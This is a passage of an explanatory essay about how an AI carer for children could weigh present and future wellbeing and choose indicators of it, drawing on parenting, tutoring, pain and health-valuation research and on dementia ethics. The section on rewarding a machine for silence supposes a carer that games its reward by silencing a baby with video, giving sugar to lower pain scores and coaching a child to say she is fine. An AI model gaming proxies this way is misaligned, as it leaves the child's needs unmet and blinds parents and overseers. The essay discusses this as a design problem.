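A carer can also do part of the job. If it makes the first loop and leaves the rest to Ana, she might get the shoe on today and still raise her later success rate to 0.6. That gives 1 + 0.6*n*, which is always better than tying the shoe for her, and better than leaving her alone if there are up to four later occasions.

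### Why the carer cannot compute the best policy

The example involves one shoe and a few choices. A real carer chooses between helping and holding back many times a day, and each choice changes what the child can do at the next one. Ten such choices a day allow 2⁷⁰ different sequences in a week (more than a billion trillion). The carer would have to predict how each sequence would affect Ana years later, and it can only guess her current skill from her attempts.

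Kleiman-Weiner accepts that computers generally couldn't find the best policy in a reasonable time, but suggests that recent work in machine learning may offer approximations. One is curriculum design, which orders tasks so that each prepares the learner for the next, such as Velcro, then a buckle, then laces. Another is safe exploration, in which the learner tries things where mistakes do little damage, as in a fenced garden. A third is maximising empowerment, which engineers have already used to build assistants. A carer using these methods would pursue something that is easier to calculate than Ana's later utility and tends to go with it, but a child can learn to do many things that are of little use to her.

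Even a carer that calculated perfectly would need a way to measure later utility. In the shoe example, each tied shoe was worth 1 by assumption. To compare shoes, friendships and the violin, the carer needs a view of what makes Ana's later life go well, and the three women she might become would disagree about that.

Her later utility may also depend on what the carer teaches her to want. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner on a small grid whose carer rewarded it for reaching a green square. After the carer left, an ordinary learner soon stopped going there. A learner that had built an internal model of the carer's rewards kept going there as reliably as before, because it rewarded itself. When the researchers trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data, the learner moved in loops, collecting more internal reward while reaching the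 square less often.

The simulation was meant to explain how values outlast the people who teach them, and reaching a green square is a very simple value. But the simulation also exposes a loophole that the two-period objective shares with final reward, which is that a carer could raise Ana's later utility by teaching her to enjoy whatever is easiest to get. The two-period model is therefore most useful after somebody has settled what is worth learning, when it can help the carer decide how much to do for her today.

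### Why parents do too much

Human carers make this choice constantly, and psychologists have begun to study how. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, model a parent who watches a child attempt something and decides after each failure whether to wait or take over. The parent cannot see the child's skill, so he starts with an estimate and lowers it each time she fails. Waiting costs time and frustration, but the child gains more by succeeding alone than by having it done for her. Leaving out discounting, their equations reduce to a simple test. The parent should allow another try as long as

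*p* × *v* > *c*

Here *p* is the parent's estimate of her chance on the next try, *v* is the extra value of her doing it herself, and *c* is the downside of waiting. Suppose Ana's father starts with *p* at 1/4 and lowers it to 1/5, then 1/6, and so on each time she fails. If *v* is 5 and *c* is 0.9, he gives her two tries. If he comes to think that dressing teaches her more and raises *v* to 8, he gives her five. If he had started with *p* at 1/10 and *v* at 5, he would have taken over at once and not have found out what she could do.

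The researchers compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents and their four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. Each child had to put on hockey gear in 11 steps, and parents could help as they liked. Beforehand, half the parents read that dressing was a chance to build skills such as problem-solving, while the rest read that it would enrich the museum visit. Parents who read about building skills took over fewer steps (β = −0.47, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.87 to −0.10). Parents also took over less when they thought their child more capable (β = −1.06) and more when a step was harder (β = 0.47).

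The note's effect was −0.83 among parents who doubted their child and close to zero among confident parents, though the evidence that the two groups differed was weak (p = 0.064). The data came from a larger project, *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2024). In its first study, 77 parents reported taking over less on tasks they saw as better opportunities to learn, which were mostly academic ones. Two experiments with 140 parents then tested whether describing dressing as an opportunity to learn would change what parents did. A single sentence seems an easy way to get parents to step back, at least during a museum visit.

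Parents often underestimate what their young children can do alone. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard asked 100 American parents how much of various tasks their four- or five-year-old could do without help (*Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*). Their estimates were about 20 percentage points too low on average. They expected children to need 5.5 minutes for the hockey gear, but children who had done it took 2.8. Another 30 parents made estimates and then watched their own child try. Afterwards, 40 per cent said without prompting that the child was more competent than they had realised, and 37 per cent said they intended to allow more independence.

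Nearly every child could finish these tasks, so the study could detect when parents underestimated their children but rarely when they overestimated them. The museum families were also well off, with a median income of $225,000 among those 30 parents. In Gopnik and colleagues, Shachnai and Leonard summarize their work with more than 400 American parents and report the same pattern of mistaken beliefs and unnecessary help. They also find that parents with lower incomes take over more, and they are still investigating why. These parents may have less time to wait.

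It is less certain how much harm this does. Shachnai and colleagues cite studies linking frequent takeovers to lower persistence and weaker self-control from about the age of four. Wang, Shachnai and Leonard, in *Hidden costs of overparenting*, report that children feel worse about their abilities when adults take over for their peers, so a carer that does everything for Ana could discourage her friends as well. But *The associations between intensive mothering beliefs, maternal overparenting behavior* notes that most research on overparenting concerns adolescents and young adults, and that some scholars expect weaker effects in early childhood.

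### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

The best experiments on machines that help too much involve schoolwork. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave Turkish high school students GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, while they practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used a version that gave hints rather than simply giving the answer. All later took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares their results with those of students who never had access.

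| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No better |

Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. The hints prevented most of the damage but did not improve what students could do alone. Both chatbots would have looked excellent if judged by practice scores. An AI carer should therefore check what the child can do without its help.

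Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes of AI help. Participants worked through fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had dropped participants who did badly in the practice stage, and the chatbot's help could have kept weak participants from being dropped. In a second experiment they screened people beforehand, and the gap among the remaining 585 participants was smaller. Those who had used the chatbot for a quarter of an hour still did worse, solving 71 per cent of the problems compared with 77 per cent for the others.

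In the second experiment, 61 per cent of participants with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent, although skipping gained them nothing. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. Since participants chose how to use it, those who asked for hints may already have been more determined. The groups had performed similarly on a short test beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

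People can also learn from explanations written by AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who received none.

We can learn little about three-year-olds from any of this. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* treats the high school experiment as evidence about primary pupils only by analogy, and suggests that younger children may be at greater risk because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking. A toddler can't decide to ask for a hint instead of an answer, so her carer decides for her, and the carer's default behaviour matters more than it does for a student.

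### An infant needs comfort first

A carer who holds back too early can do great damage. If nobody comes to a baby crying alone in her cot, she goes without comfort now, may be worse off later, and gains no useful practice from it. According to attachment theory, a leading account of how children bond with their carers, a child explores because she has a secure base, a person she can count on to return to. Christian quotes the psychologist Nim Tottenham on the apparent paradox that "initial dependence gives rise to independence".

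Gopnik points to considerable evidence that a lack of early care harms later mental and physical health. She notes that the test-score gains from early care programmes may fade within a few years, while effects on health or on the chance of going to prison last longer. She suggests that early care works more by giving children a protected period to learn than by teaching particular skills.

Most evidence about neglect comes from comparing children whose lives differ in many other ways. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, is a rare exception. Romania had very little foster care at the time and kept many abandoned children in institutions, where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after large groups. The researchers recruited 136 children aged about six months to two and a half years, set up a foster care programme, and offered places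 to a randomly chosen half. The rest received the usual care, though the researchers did not stop the authorities from moving them to families later.

At four and a half, the children in the foster care group had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 in the other group. Both groups scored far below local children raised by their own families. About half of the foster care group were securely attached to their carer at three and a half, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. Because the children were assigned at random, the difference in care probably caused these differences. But the trial compared families with severely understaffed institutions, so it can't show how quickly a parent in an ordinary home should answer a cry, and it gives no reason to worry about a delay of a few minutes.

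For a young baby, then, helping is usually better both now and later. Her present and later interests begin to conflict gradually, as she becomes able to do things she could learn to do better. Even then, a carer can comfort her without helping with the task. When Ana throws her shoe across the hall, her father can hold her until she calms down and still leave the shoe for her to try again.

An AI carer could judge some of this better than a parent can, because it could remember every attempt the child had made and so need not underestimate her as parents do. But in the model of parental takeovers, the parent eventually ties the child's shoe because he has somewhere to be, and the AI has no such deadline. If its developers counted only its own time, *c*, the model's penalty for waiting, would be zero, and the AI would let the child keep trying however long she cried. They would have to include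 her distress in *c*, and for a baby, distress should make up nearly all of it.

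## How can a carer tell how a child is doing?

A carer has to notice that a baby is distressed before it can give her distress its proper weight. Crying is the obvious sign, but a baby can hurt without crying, and she can cry because she is overtired and about to fall asleep. Whatever a carer aims at, the signs it observes can be similarly unreliable. A theory of wellbeing is an account of what is good for Ana, while an indicator is something her carer can observe that usually accompanies that good.

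With adults, a doctor can narrow the gap by asking. With children, what a carer can observe or ask depends heavily on their age.

### Pain in newborns

For a long time many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain. Early researchers took babies' reactions for reflexes, and in the 1980s surgeons routinely operated on infants using drugs that stopped them moving, without adequate pain relief. Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) recount this history in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* and test the assumption behind it. They pricked the feet of ten adults and ten babies less than a week old inside a brain scanner. Of the 20 brain regions that responded in the adults, 18 also responded in the babies, including the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain feels. The two exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal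 cortex, which in adults seem to help give pain its emotional significance and anticipate what comes next.

The babies also seemed more sensitive, since a prick that activated less than 1 per cent of the adult brain activated 14 per cent of theirs. Goksan and colleagues admit that inferring an experience from a scan is "highly speculative", but they argue that the inference gets stronger the more a baby's brain activity resembles that of adults who can say what they feel. That seems reasonable, and a carer that treated these babies as feeling no pain would be taking a serious risk.

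Hospitals cannot scan a baby at every injection, so they use pain scales. According to the trial protocol *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the best-validated scale for premature babies is the Premature Infant Pain Profile, which combines changes in heart rate, blood oxygen and facial expression. This scale can miss mild pain. In *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour*, ten newborns averaged 2.8 points on it at rest and 3.9 after a prick as strong as the hardest one Goksan and colleagues used on babies. The difference was not statistically significant.

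Brain recordings can miss pain too. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, researchers recorded electrical brain activity from 49 newborns while a nurse or doctor cut their heels for a blood test. The typical pain-related wave appeared in only 33 of them, but the other 16 may still have felt something. The brain response and the babies' behaviour also did not match when the babies were under stress, so neither is a reliable check on the other.

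An AI carer at home would probably have to rely on a microphone and a camera. A detector that uses them can seem much more reliable in a laboratory than it would be at home, because babies are quiet most of the time. Suppose a developer tests a cry detector on equal numbers of crying and quiet recordings, and it classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. If a baby at home cries for two hours a day, the detector will flag 114 of the 120 minutes of crying, but also 66 of the other 1,320 minutes, so only 63 per cent of its alarms will be right. If it detected pain with the same accuracy, and the baby was in pain for ten minutes a day, only about 12 per cent of its alarms would be right. A television or a brother crying in the next room would cause more false alarms.

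### When children can answer for themselves

Ana can say that her tummy hurts, but a questionnaire about her life in general is harder for her, because she has to think back over several days and fit her answer to a scale. The EQ-5D-Y, a widely used health questionnaire for children, is meant to be completed by children themselves from the age of eight. An adult can answer for those aged four to seven, as *An investigation of age dependency in Dutch and Chinese values for EQ-5D-Y* explains.

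The age at which a child can reliably report how she is doing depends on how hard the question is. *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* (Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which children under seven had trouble rating states of health on a line from worst to best, and children of 11 and under struggled to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. A six-year-old who can't do either task could still tell her carer where it hurts.

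For younger children, researchers mostly rely on proxy reports, in which another person, usually a parent or nurse, describes the child's wellbeing. Researchers can get some idea of how accurate these reports are by comparing them with the answers of children old enough to speak for themselves. *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* compared the answers of 105 children in Nepal with those of their parents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.61 for physical functioning and 0.52 for emotions, but only 0.19 for social life and 0.17 for school.

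Parents presumably do better on what they can see. Among 18 pairs of mothers and children in *Quality of Life (QoL) of Children and Adolescents*, a study of childhood cancer, agreement was 0.94 for walking about, 0.13 for worry and sadness, and 0.00 for pain. With so few pairs, the true figure for pain could be anywhere between −0.56 and 0.56. Still, it is alarming that these mothers might judge pain no better than chance. In *Elementary School-Aged Children's and Parents' Report of Health-Related Quality of Life*, correlations between parents' and older pupils' answers ranged from 0.19 to 0.49. Even at 0.49, parents' answers account for only about a quarter of the variation in the children's.

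A carer can't correct for this by adding a fixed amount to parents' ratings. In the primary school study, parents of the younger pupils rated their children's lives better than the children did. Parents of seriously ill children tend to err in the other direction. The review *Quality Of Life in Children With Home Mechanical Ventilation* found that parents of children who needed machines to help them breathe mostly gave lower ratings than the children did. *Health-related Quality of Life in Children and Adolescents After Successful Treatment* found the same among 43 parent-child pairs a year after treatment for hepatitis C, most clearly for psychological wellbeing and school.

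Parents' state of mind may also affect their answers. In *Children's Internalizing Symptoms and Well-Being*, parents' own mental quality of life was the strongest independent predictor of how they rated their child's quality of life. The researchers did not ask the children, so it is unclear whether unhappy parents see their children's lives as worse or their children really are doing worse.

When a parent and child disagree, the child is usually the better judge of how something feels. The parent may know more about how often the child misses school. Averaging the two reports would be a mistake. If a girl rates her week at 9 and her father rates it at 3, the average of 6 matches neither account and hides the disagreement, which is the most useful thing her carer could have learned.

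### How health economists value a child's health

Health economists have had to put numbers on the wellbeing of children who cannot be asked, because health services must decide which treatments to pay for. Their usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by the person's health, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. A treatment that raised a child's health from 0.4 to 0.9 for ten years would be worth 5 QALYs.

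The standard version of the EQ-5D-Y covers walking about, looking after oneself, usual activities such as school and play, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each is rated 1 (no problems), 2 (some problems) or 3 (a lot of problems). A child's health is written as the five ratings in order, so 12323 describes a girl who walks without difficulty, has some trouble washing and dressing and a lot of trouble with her usual activities, is in some pain and is very unhappy. There are 243 possible combinations.

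The digits describe her health but don't show how bad it is, so researchers ask adults to judge that. In one kind of task, an adult compares two health states and chooses the better one for a ten-year-old. Many such choices show how much weight people give to each problem, but not where the states lie between full health and death. Researchers therefore add a second task, the time trade-off. An adult considers a child who would live for ten years in some state of ill health, and decides how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is six, the state gets a value of 0.6.

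Some states seem worse than death. To value one, the adult compares a shorter healthy life with ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. If four healthy years would be just as good, the state's value is (4 − 10)/10, or −0.6. Many people dislike these tasks. *‘Like holding the axe on who should live or not’* (Åström, Conte and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with adolescents and adults about them, and its title reflects the discomfort.

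Adults judge ill health differently depending on whom they have in mind. Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, note that adults have been more reluctant to give up years of life for a ten-year-old than for themselves, which makes a child's ill health look less bad. But *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods* found that pain and unhappiness lowered the value of a life more when adults were choosing for a ten-year-old.

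Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues (2025), in *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations*, had 200 Hungarian adults value some of the same health states both for themselves and for a child. The average was 0.28 either way. When adults thought a state was better than death for a child, they valued it slightly higher for the child than for themselves, and when they thought it was worse than death, they valued it lower. Some of this pattern could be an artefact of sorting the answers by the values given for the child, since random error in those values would make them look more extreme. Adults who agreed that a child's life is worth more than an adult's tended to give higher values for the child relative to their own. So a number that looks like a measure of the child's health partly reflects the adult's moral views.

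Older children can do the choice task themselves. Prevolnik Rupel and colleagues gave it to 11- to 17-year-olds and adults in Germany, Slovenia and Spain and analysed the answers of 2,129 adolescents and 3,109 adults. The adolescents made fewer illogical choices overall. Both groups ranked the problems in broadly similar ways, but in Slovenia and Spain the adolescents gave more weight to walking and looking after oneself, and less to pain. A health service that used their answers might find wheelchairs somewhat better value and pain relief somewhat worse. However, the adolescents were choosing for themselves and the adults for an imagined ten-year-old, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from who was answering and how much from whom they were answering for.

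### Valuing the health of infants and toddlers

A one-year-old cannot complete a choice task. The EuroQol Group, which maintains the EQ-5D-Y, is developing EQ-TIPS, a questionnaire for children up to age three in which parents report on movement, eating or drinking, sleep, pain, managing emotions, interacting with others and play. In *Valuing health states for infants and toddlers*, Devlin, Roudijk and colleagues (2025) consider how to assign values to the answers.

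Devlin and colleagues think it probably makes no sense to ask parents what their baby would prefer, because an infant may not have preferences about states of health, and a parent can't report preferences that don't exist. Desire theory has much the same problem with small children. The alternative is to ask adults what they themselves would prefer for a baby. Devlin and colleagues see a good case for asking parents, who know what life with a baby is like and already make all the baby's decisions. But health services normally use the views of the general public, whose taxes pay for treatment.

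Parents' answers could also reflect more than the baby's current wellbeing. A mother who has not slept for a month may rate broken sleep as dreadful partly for her own sake. A father may rate trouble with movement as very bad partly because he fears it will delay his daughter's development. Devlin and colleagues discuss both effects. A questionnaire used by an AI carer would need to separate these concerns from how the baby is doing now.

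The time trade-off is also hard to use at this age, because ten years of a one-year-old's problems would last until she was 11, long after the questionnaire stopped applying to her. Researchers could use a single year instead, but people may then refuse to trade any of it. Another toddler questionnaire, HuPS, avoids new valuation tasks by matching each of its descriptions to one in an older questionnaire that already has values. Those values came from adults, who were not thinking specifically of toddlers.

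EQ-TIPS does not yet have weights for how much each problem matters, so *Performance of the Experimental EuroQol Toddler and Infant Populations (EQ-TIPS) and PedsQL* adds up the levels. This makes a lot of pain count as much as a lot of trouble with play. Few parents would agree with that, and in *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, adults who valued the child questionnaire gave pain the most weight.

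### Healthy countries and satisfied children

Governments face the same choice of indicators on a larger scale. UNICEF's *Unequal Chances*, published in May 2026, ranks wealthy countries on three aspects of child wellbeing, using two indicators for each. It measures physical health by the death rate between the ages of five and 14 and the share of children who are overweight. It measures mental wellbeing by life satisfaction at 15 and teenage suicide, and skills by ability in reading and mathematics and how easily 15-year-olds say they make friends. Safety is not a separate aspect, though fatal road accidents count towards the death rate.

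| Country | Physical health (of 41) | Mental wellbeing (of 37) | Skills (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Japan | 3 | 32 | 12 |
| Czechia | 4 | 25 | 31 |
| Slovenia | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Republic of Korea | 30 | 34 | 3 |
| Romania | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| Croatia | 34 | 7 | 4 |

Which country's children seem to be doing better depends on what is measured. Japan ranks above Romania for children's health but below it for mental wellbeing. UNICEF UK's *Children’s wellbeing in world’s wealthiest countries took sharp turn for the worse*, an account of the previous year's rankings, reports that the United Kingdom came joint second from last for life satisfaction but 15th of 41 for skills.

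The life satisfaction figures come from a single question, in which 15-year-olds rate their lives from 0 to 10. The share who gave a rating above 5 ranged from 43 per cent in Türkiye to 87 per cent in the Netherlands. The OECD, which runs the survey, warns that differences between countries in what students report may reflect different habits of answering, so some of that gap may come from how students use the scale. Test scores and death rates avoid this problem, but they don't measure what children think of their lives.

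The choice of indicator also affects how much poverty seems to matter. UNICEF reports that 77 per cent of the most advantaged 15-year-olds had high life satisfaction, compared with 67 per cent of the least advantaged. For basic proficiency in reading and mathematics, the figures were 83 and 42 per cent. The survey can't show whether poorer children have adapted to having less, as Sen would suspect, or whether money matters more for schoolwork than for life satisfaction.

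Rankings can also change quickly. Romania rose from 16th overall in 2025 to ninth in 2026, although UNICEF had newer data for only two of the six indicators. None of the six covers children under five, so a country could treat its three-year-olds badly for years before its ranking showed it.

### A measure needs a purpose

Alexandrova, who proposed one of the lists of children's goods, also argues that no single measure of wellbeing is right for every purpose. What people mean when they ask how someone is doing depends on who is asking and what they intend to do about it. A nurse deciding whether to give a baby pain relief and a minister deciding where to build playgrounds both care about children's wellbeing, but they need different information. Researchers therefore have to show that a measure suits a particular use, not just that its items correlate with one another. They also have to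 make value judgements about what to include, and Alexandrova thinks they should make these openly.

The measures described here support her argument. A pain scale helps the nurse but would be a poor way to compare Play with Training, since Play includes more grazed knees. The EQ-5D-Y suits a health service comparing treatments, but a healthy child with no friends could score 11111, the best possible result. Life satisfaction at 15 may help a government notice that something has gone wrong, but it is measured 12 years too late to help Ana's carer.

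An AI carer has to decide within a minute whether to pick a baby up, within a month whether her nursery suits her, and within a few years whether her upbringing is going well. A developer who wanted one score for all three decisions would probably choose the indicator the carer could measure most often, which is likely to be crying or smiling.

### Rewarding a machine for silence

Suppose a developer rewards a carer for every evening on which a microphone picks up no crying. At first, silence is a good indicator that the baby is comfortable. Out of 100 evenings, she is comfortable on 80 and quiet on 76 of those. On the other 20 she is hungry or her ear hurts, and she is quiet on only four. So she is comfortable on 76 of the 80 quiet evenings, or 95 per cent.

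The carer then discovers that a bright video silences her even when her ear hurts. She is now quiet on 19 of the 20 bad evenings, and the good evenings are unchanged.

| | Before the reward | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable evenings | 80 | 80 |
| Evenings with crying | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that she is comfortable if she is quiet | 95% | 80% |

Crying has fallen by three quarters, and the baby is no better off. Her parents can also no longer use her silence to judge whether she is comfortable, because she was comfortable on 80 per cent of evenings anyway, and they have lost their best way of finding out about the earache. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Quiet went with comfort only because discomfort usually made the baby cry, and the reward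 gave the carer a reason to stop the crying whether or not the discomfort was relieved.

Something similar can happen with real pain scales. Goksan and colleagues cite a study in which a little sugar solution lowered babies' pain scores during a painful procedure without reducing the brain's response to it. A machine rewarded for low pain scores would learn to give sugar before every needle. That might still be kind, because the sugar may relieve something that the brain recording misses. *Multicentre, randomised controlled trial to investigate the effects of parental touch* points out that the recording does not capture every aspect of pain. But the machine would give the sugar whether or not it helped, because its reward depends only on the score.

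A carer can also be misled by a score without doing anything obviously wrong. Suppose it tries many ways of settling a baby and keeps the one with the highest score, where each score is the sum of her real comfort and some random error. If comfort and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over a typical method is error. The more methods the carer tries, the more the winning score tends to overstate the baby's comfort, even though her real comfort also tends to rise.

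Adding indicators makes cheating harder, but a carer could learn to influence those too. If its reward included parents' ratings of their child, it might raise the ratings by cheering up the parents, because these ratings closely follow parents' own mental health. If its reward included Ana's answers, it could teach her to say she was fine.

A better precaution is to keep some indicators out of the reward. A nurse could visit every few months, examine the baby's ears and watch her with the carer switched off, and the carer would gain nothing by changing what the nurse found. But if the developers built 50 versions of the carer and sold the one with the best reports from nurses, they would be selecting for good reports just as the machine had selected for silence, only more slowly.

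## How do beings who will never state preferences, or once did, differ from children?

A baby cannot tell a visiting nurse how her carer treats her. Neither can many people with advanced dementia, some people with profound cognitive disabilities, or any animal. But they differ in whether and when they have settled preferences. Ana will probably have them in fifteen years. A woman with dementia had them for decades and has lost some of them. A man with a profound cognitive disability may have strong likes and dislikes all his life without ever forming a view about how to live, and the same is true of a hen.

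In the table, Margo is a patient whom philosophers often discuss. Tom is an invented 30-year-old with a profound cognitive disability. He does not speak, but he turns towards music and pushes away food he dislikes.

| Aim | Ana | Margo | Tom | A hen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Preferences at another time | Later ones, which her carer helps to form | Earlier ones, already fixed | Perhaps none | None |
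| Objective goods | Play, friends, learning | Company, music, perhaps dignity | Affection, play, music | Scratching, nesting, other hens |
| Capabilities | Most are still to come | Her carer can help her keep some | Some with support, others through a guardian | Those typical of hens |

Only happiness means much the same in every column. That would be convenient for a developer who wanted to sell one carer for all four, but the convenience is not evidence that happiness is the right aim.

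### Should Margo's earlier wishes decide?

Margo was a middle-aged woman with advancing dementia. According to *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers, 2020), she was very sociable, clearly enjoyed her life and expressed no wish to die. Suppose that, before her illness, she had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. She now has a chest infection that antibiotics would cure. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that her carers should follow the directive and let her die.

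Dworkin's argument about Margo's wellbeing relies on two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences, such as the warmth of a heater on a cold day. Critical interests are in what one values becoming real, whether or not one experiences it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who loves his wooden boat. Other people can look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. Dworkin thought critical interests matter more, and that a patient like Margo no longer forms new ones. If she once believed that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, preventing those years could still be good for her, even though she has forgotten the belief.

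Dworkin also argued from autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asks why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person who makes it. His preferred answer is that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values. A healthy woman who decides how others should treat her in dementia is deciding what kind of life she will have led, so her decision still counts later. He calls this precedent autonomy. The other answer he considers, that people usually know their own interests best, gives little support to a directive because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

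He supports it with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. An accident leaves the man temporarily deranged, and he demands one. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate the man's autonomy, since he will recover and be appalled. But if the man were sane and simply found that he wanted to live, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if the man were sure to regret it the next day. Expected regret therefore can't justify refusing the deranged man. Dworkin infers that the refusal is justified because the man has lost the capacity to change his mind.

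The two cases show that later regret is not enough to justify refusing treatment. They do not show that lost capacity alone is enough, because the deranged man has lost his capacity but will also regret the transfusion when he recovers, whereas Margo will never recover to regret the antibiotics.

Dworkin accepts that his view has "austere consequences", since it can mean refusing treatment to someone who pleads for it. It also covers few patients, because precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the patient's current situation, and most people with dementia never made one. An AI carer that had read forty years of Margo's letters might guess very accurately what she would have decided. On Dworkin's view, that guess could help show what is good for her, but it would not have the authority of a decision.

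The philosopher Jeff McMahan also sides with the earlier Margo, partly because her earlier self was rational and lived the longer and more unified part of her life. For Ana, the same reasons would favour the adult over the child, and so perhaps Training over Play.

### Her life as it is now

Rebecca Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, argues for limits on advance directives. Researchers have found that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will harm their wellbeing. Patients with dementia often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded, and many forget the values behind their instructions. Dresser wants doctors and families to examine how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject those that would cause pain or distress.

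Not every advance refusal of treatment rests on a mistaken prediction. Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes an imaginary patient, Rupina, who knew that some people with dementia are happy but refused treatment in advance because she disliked the thought of her life ending that way. Now that she has dementia, she is content most of the time and afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her, even though her directive contained no obvious mistake. People sometimes achieve what they valued and find they are no better off, so fulfilling an autonomous choice isn't always good for the person who made it.

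As Byers explains, Hawkins holds that something is good for a person only if, at the time, it improves her experience or she values it. This is close to Skelton's view of the hockey player who stopped enjoying the game.

Hawkins is convincing about what is good for Rupina. It is hard to see how dying in fear could benefit a woman just because it fits a plan she no longer cares about. But Hawkins leaves open whether her carers should follow the directive out of respect for her autonomy, and also warns that happy patients like Rupina are not typical. Many people with Alzheimer's disease are often frightened or anxious.

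Going only by a patient's present experience causes problems at the very end of life. *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients* (Dresser, 2004) describes a New Jersey court's test for patients whose wishes are unknown. Doctors may stop treatment only if the burdens of the patient's life clearly outweigh its pleasures and she has severe, unavoidable pain. A permanently unconscious patient feels no pain, so her treatment would have to continue. Yet in several surveys at least 80 per cent of people said that if they were in that condition, they would want their families to be able to end life support. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would want, but it might then treat lost dignity as a reason to stop treating a woman with mild dementia who is comfortable with a life that other people find humiliating.

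### Can Margo still value things?

Both sides can make Margo sound as if she had only pleasures left. Agnieszka Jaworska disputes this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*. Autonomy, as Dworkin describes it, involves having values and being able to act on them, and dementia can damage the ability to act on values long before the ability to hold them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks the ability to value is the one that matters, and that a carer can supply the rest.

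Dworkin and Jaworska would reach different verdicts in some cases. Suppose a woman once prized her independence above everything and refused to live with dementia. She has since lost interest in independence but still cares deeply about her family. Dworkin would follow her earlier concern for independence, while Jaworska would follow her present concern for her family. Clinicians seem closer to Jaworska. According to *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, they tend to favour patients' present preferences, while philosophers usually favour the advance directive.

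Jaworska's distinction also helps with everyday decisions, such as what to serve for lunch. Suppose Margo was a vegetarian for forty years and now reaches for a ham sandwich. If she puts it down when someone mentions that ham comes from pigs, she still cares about animals and had only lost track of what was in the sandwich, so her carer should offer her cheese. If she seems to understand and keeps eating, she may no longer hold that value. One lunch isn't enough to tell, but a carer who watches several will learn something about her current values that they couldn't learn from her old letters or her evident pleasure in ham.

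### One list for every citizen

Tom has no earlier self whose preferences a carer could consult. Traditional social contract theories, which treat justice as an agreement among roughly equal parties, offer little guidance on his case. Silvers and Stein explain in *Disability and the Social Contract* that Nussbaum proposes to bring people with disabilities and animals within the scope of justice.

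Nussbaum keeps the same ten capabilities for all people, whatever their abilities. A shorter list for Tom would make it easy for a government to decide that he didn't need an education. Where he cannot exercise a capability himself, a guardian may do it for him. She applies this even to voting. If stigma or a badly designed ballot stops someone from voting, the state should remove the obstacle. If a woman can form a view but needs someone else to cast the vote, her guardian can follow her wishes. If she cannot form a view at all, Nussbaum would still let the guardian vote in her interests, as guardians already do with property and contracts.

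One could object that this gives the guardian two votes. Nussbaum would reply that without it Tom would never have a vote, whereas Ana only has to wait fifteen years for hers. The arrangement works for only part of the list, though. A guardian can vote or sign a lease for Tom, but nobody can play, love his sister or enjoy the sun for him. For those items, his carer has to aim at what he actually does and feels, as Schweiger and Graf recommend for young children.

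A single list could also lead somebody to conclude that Tom's life is a failure, because it includes planning one's life, which he may never do. It is better to treat the list as what other people owe him than as a way to grade him.

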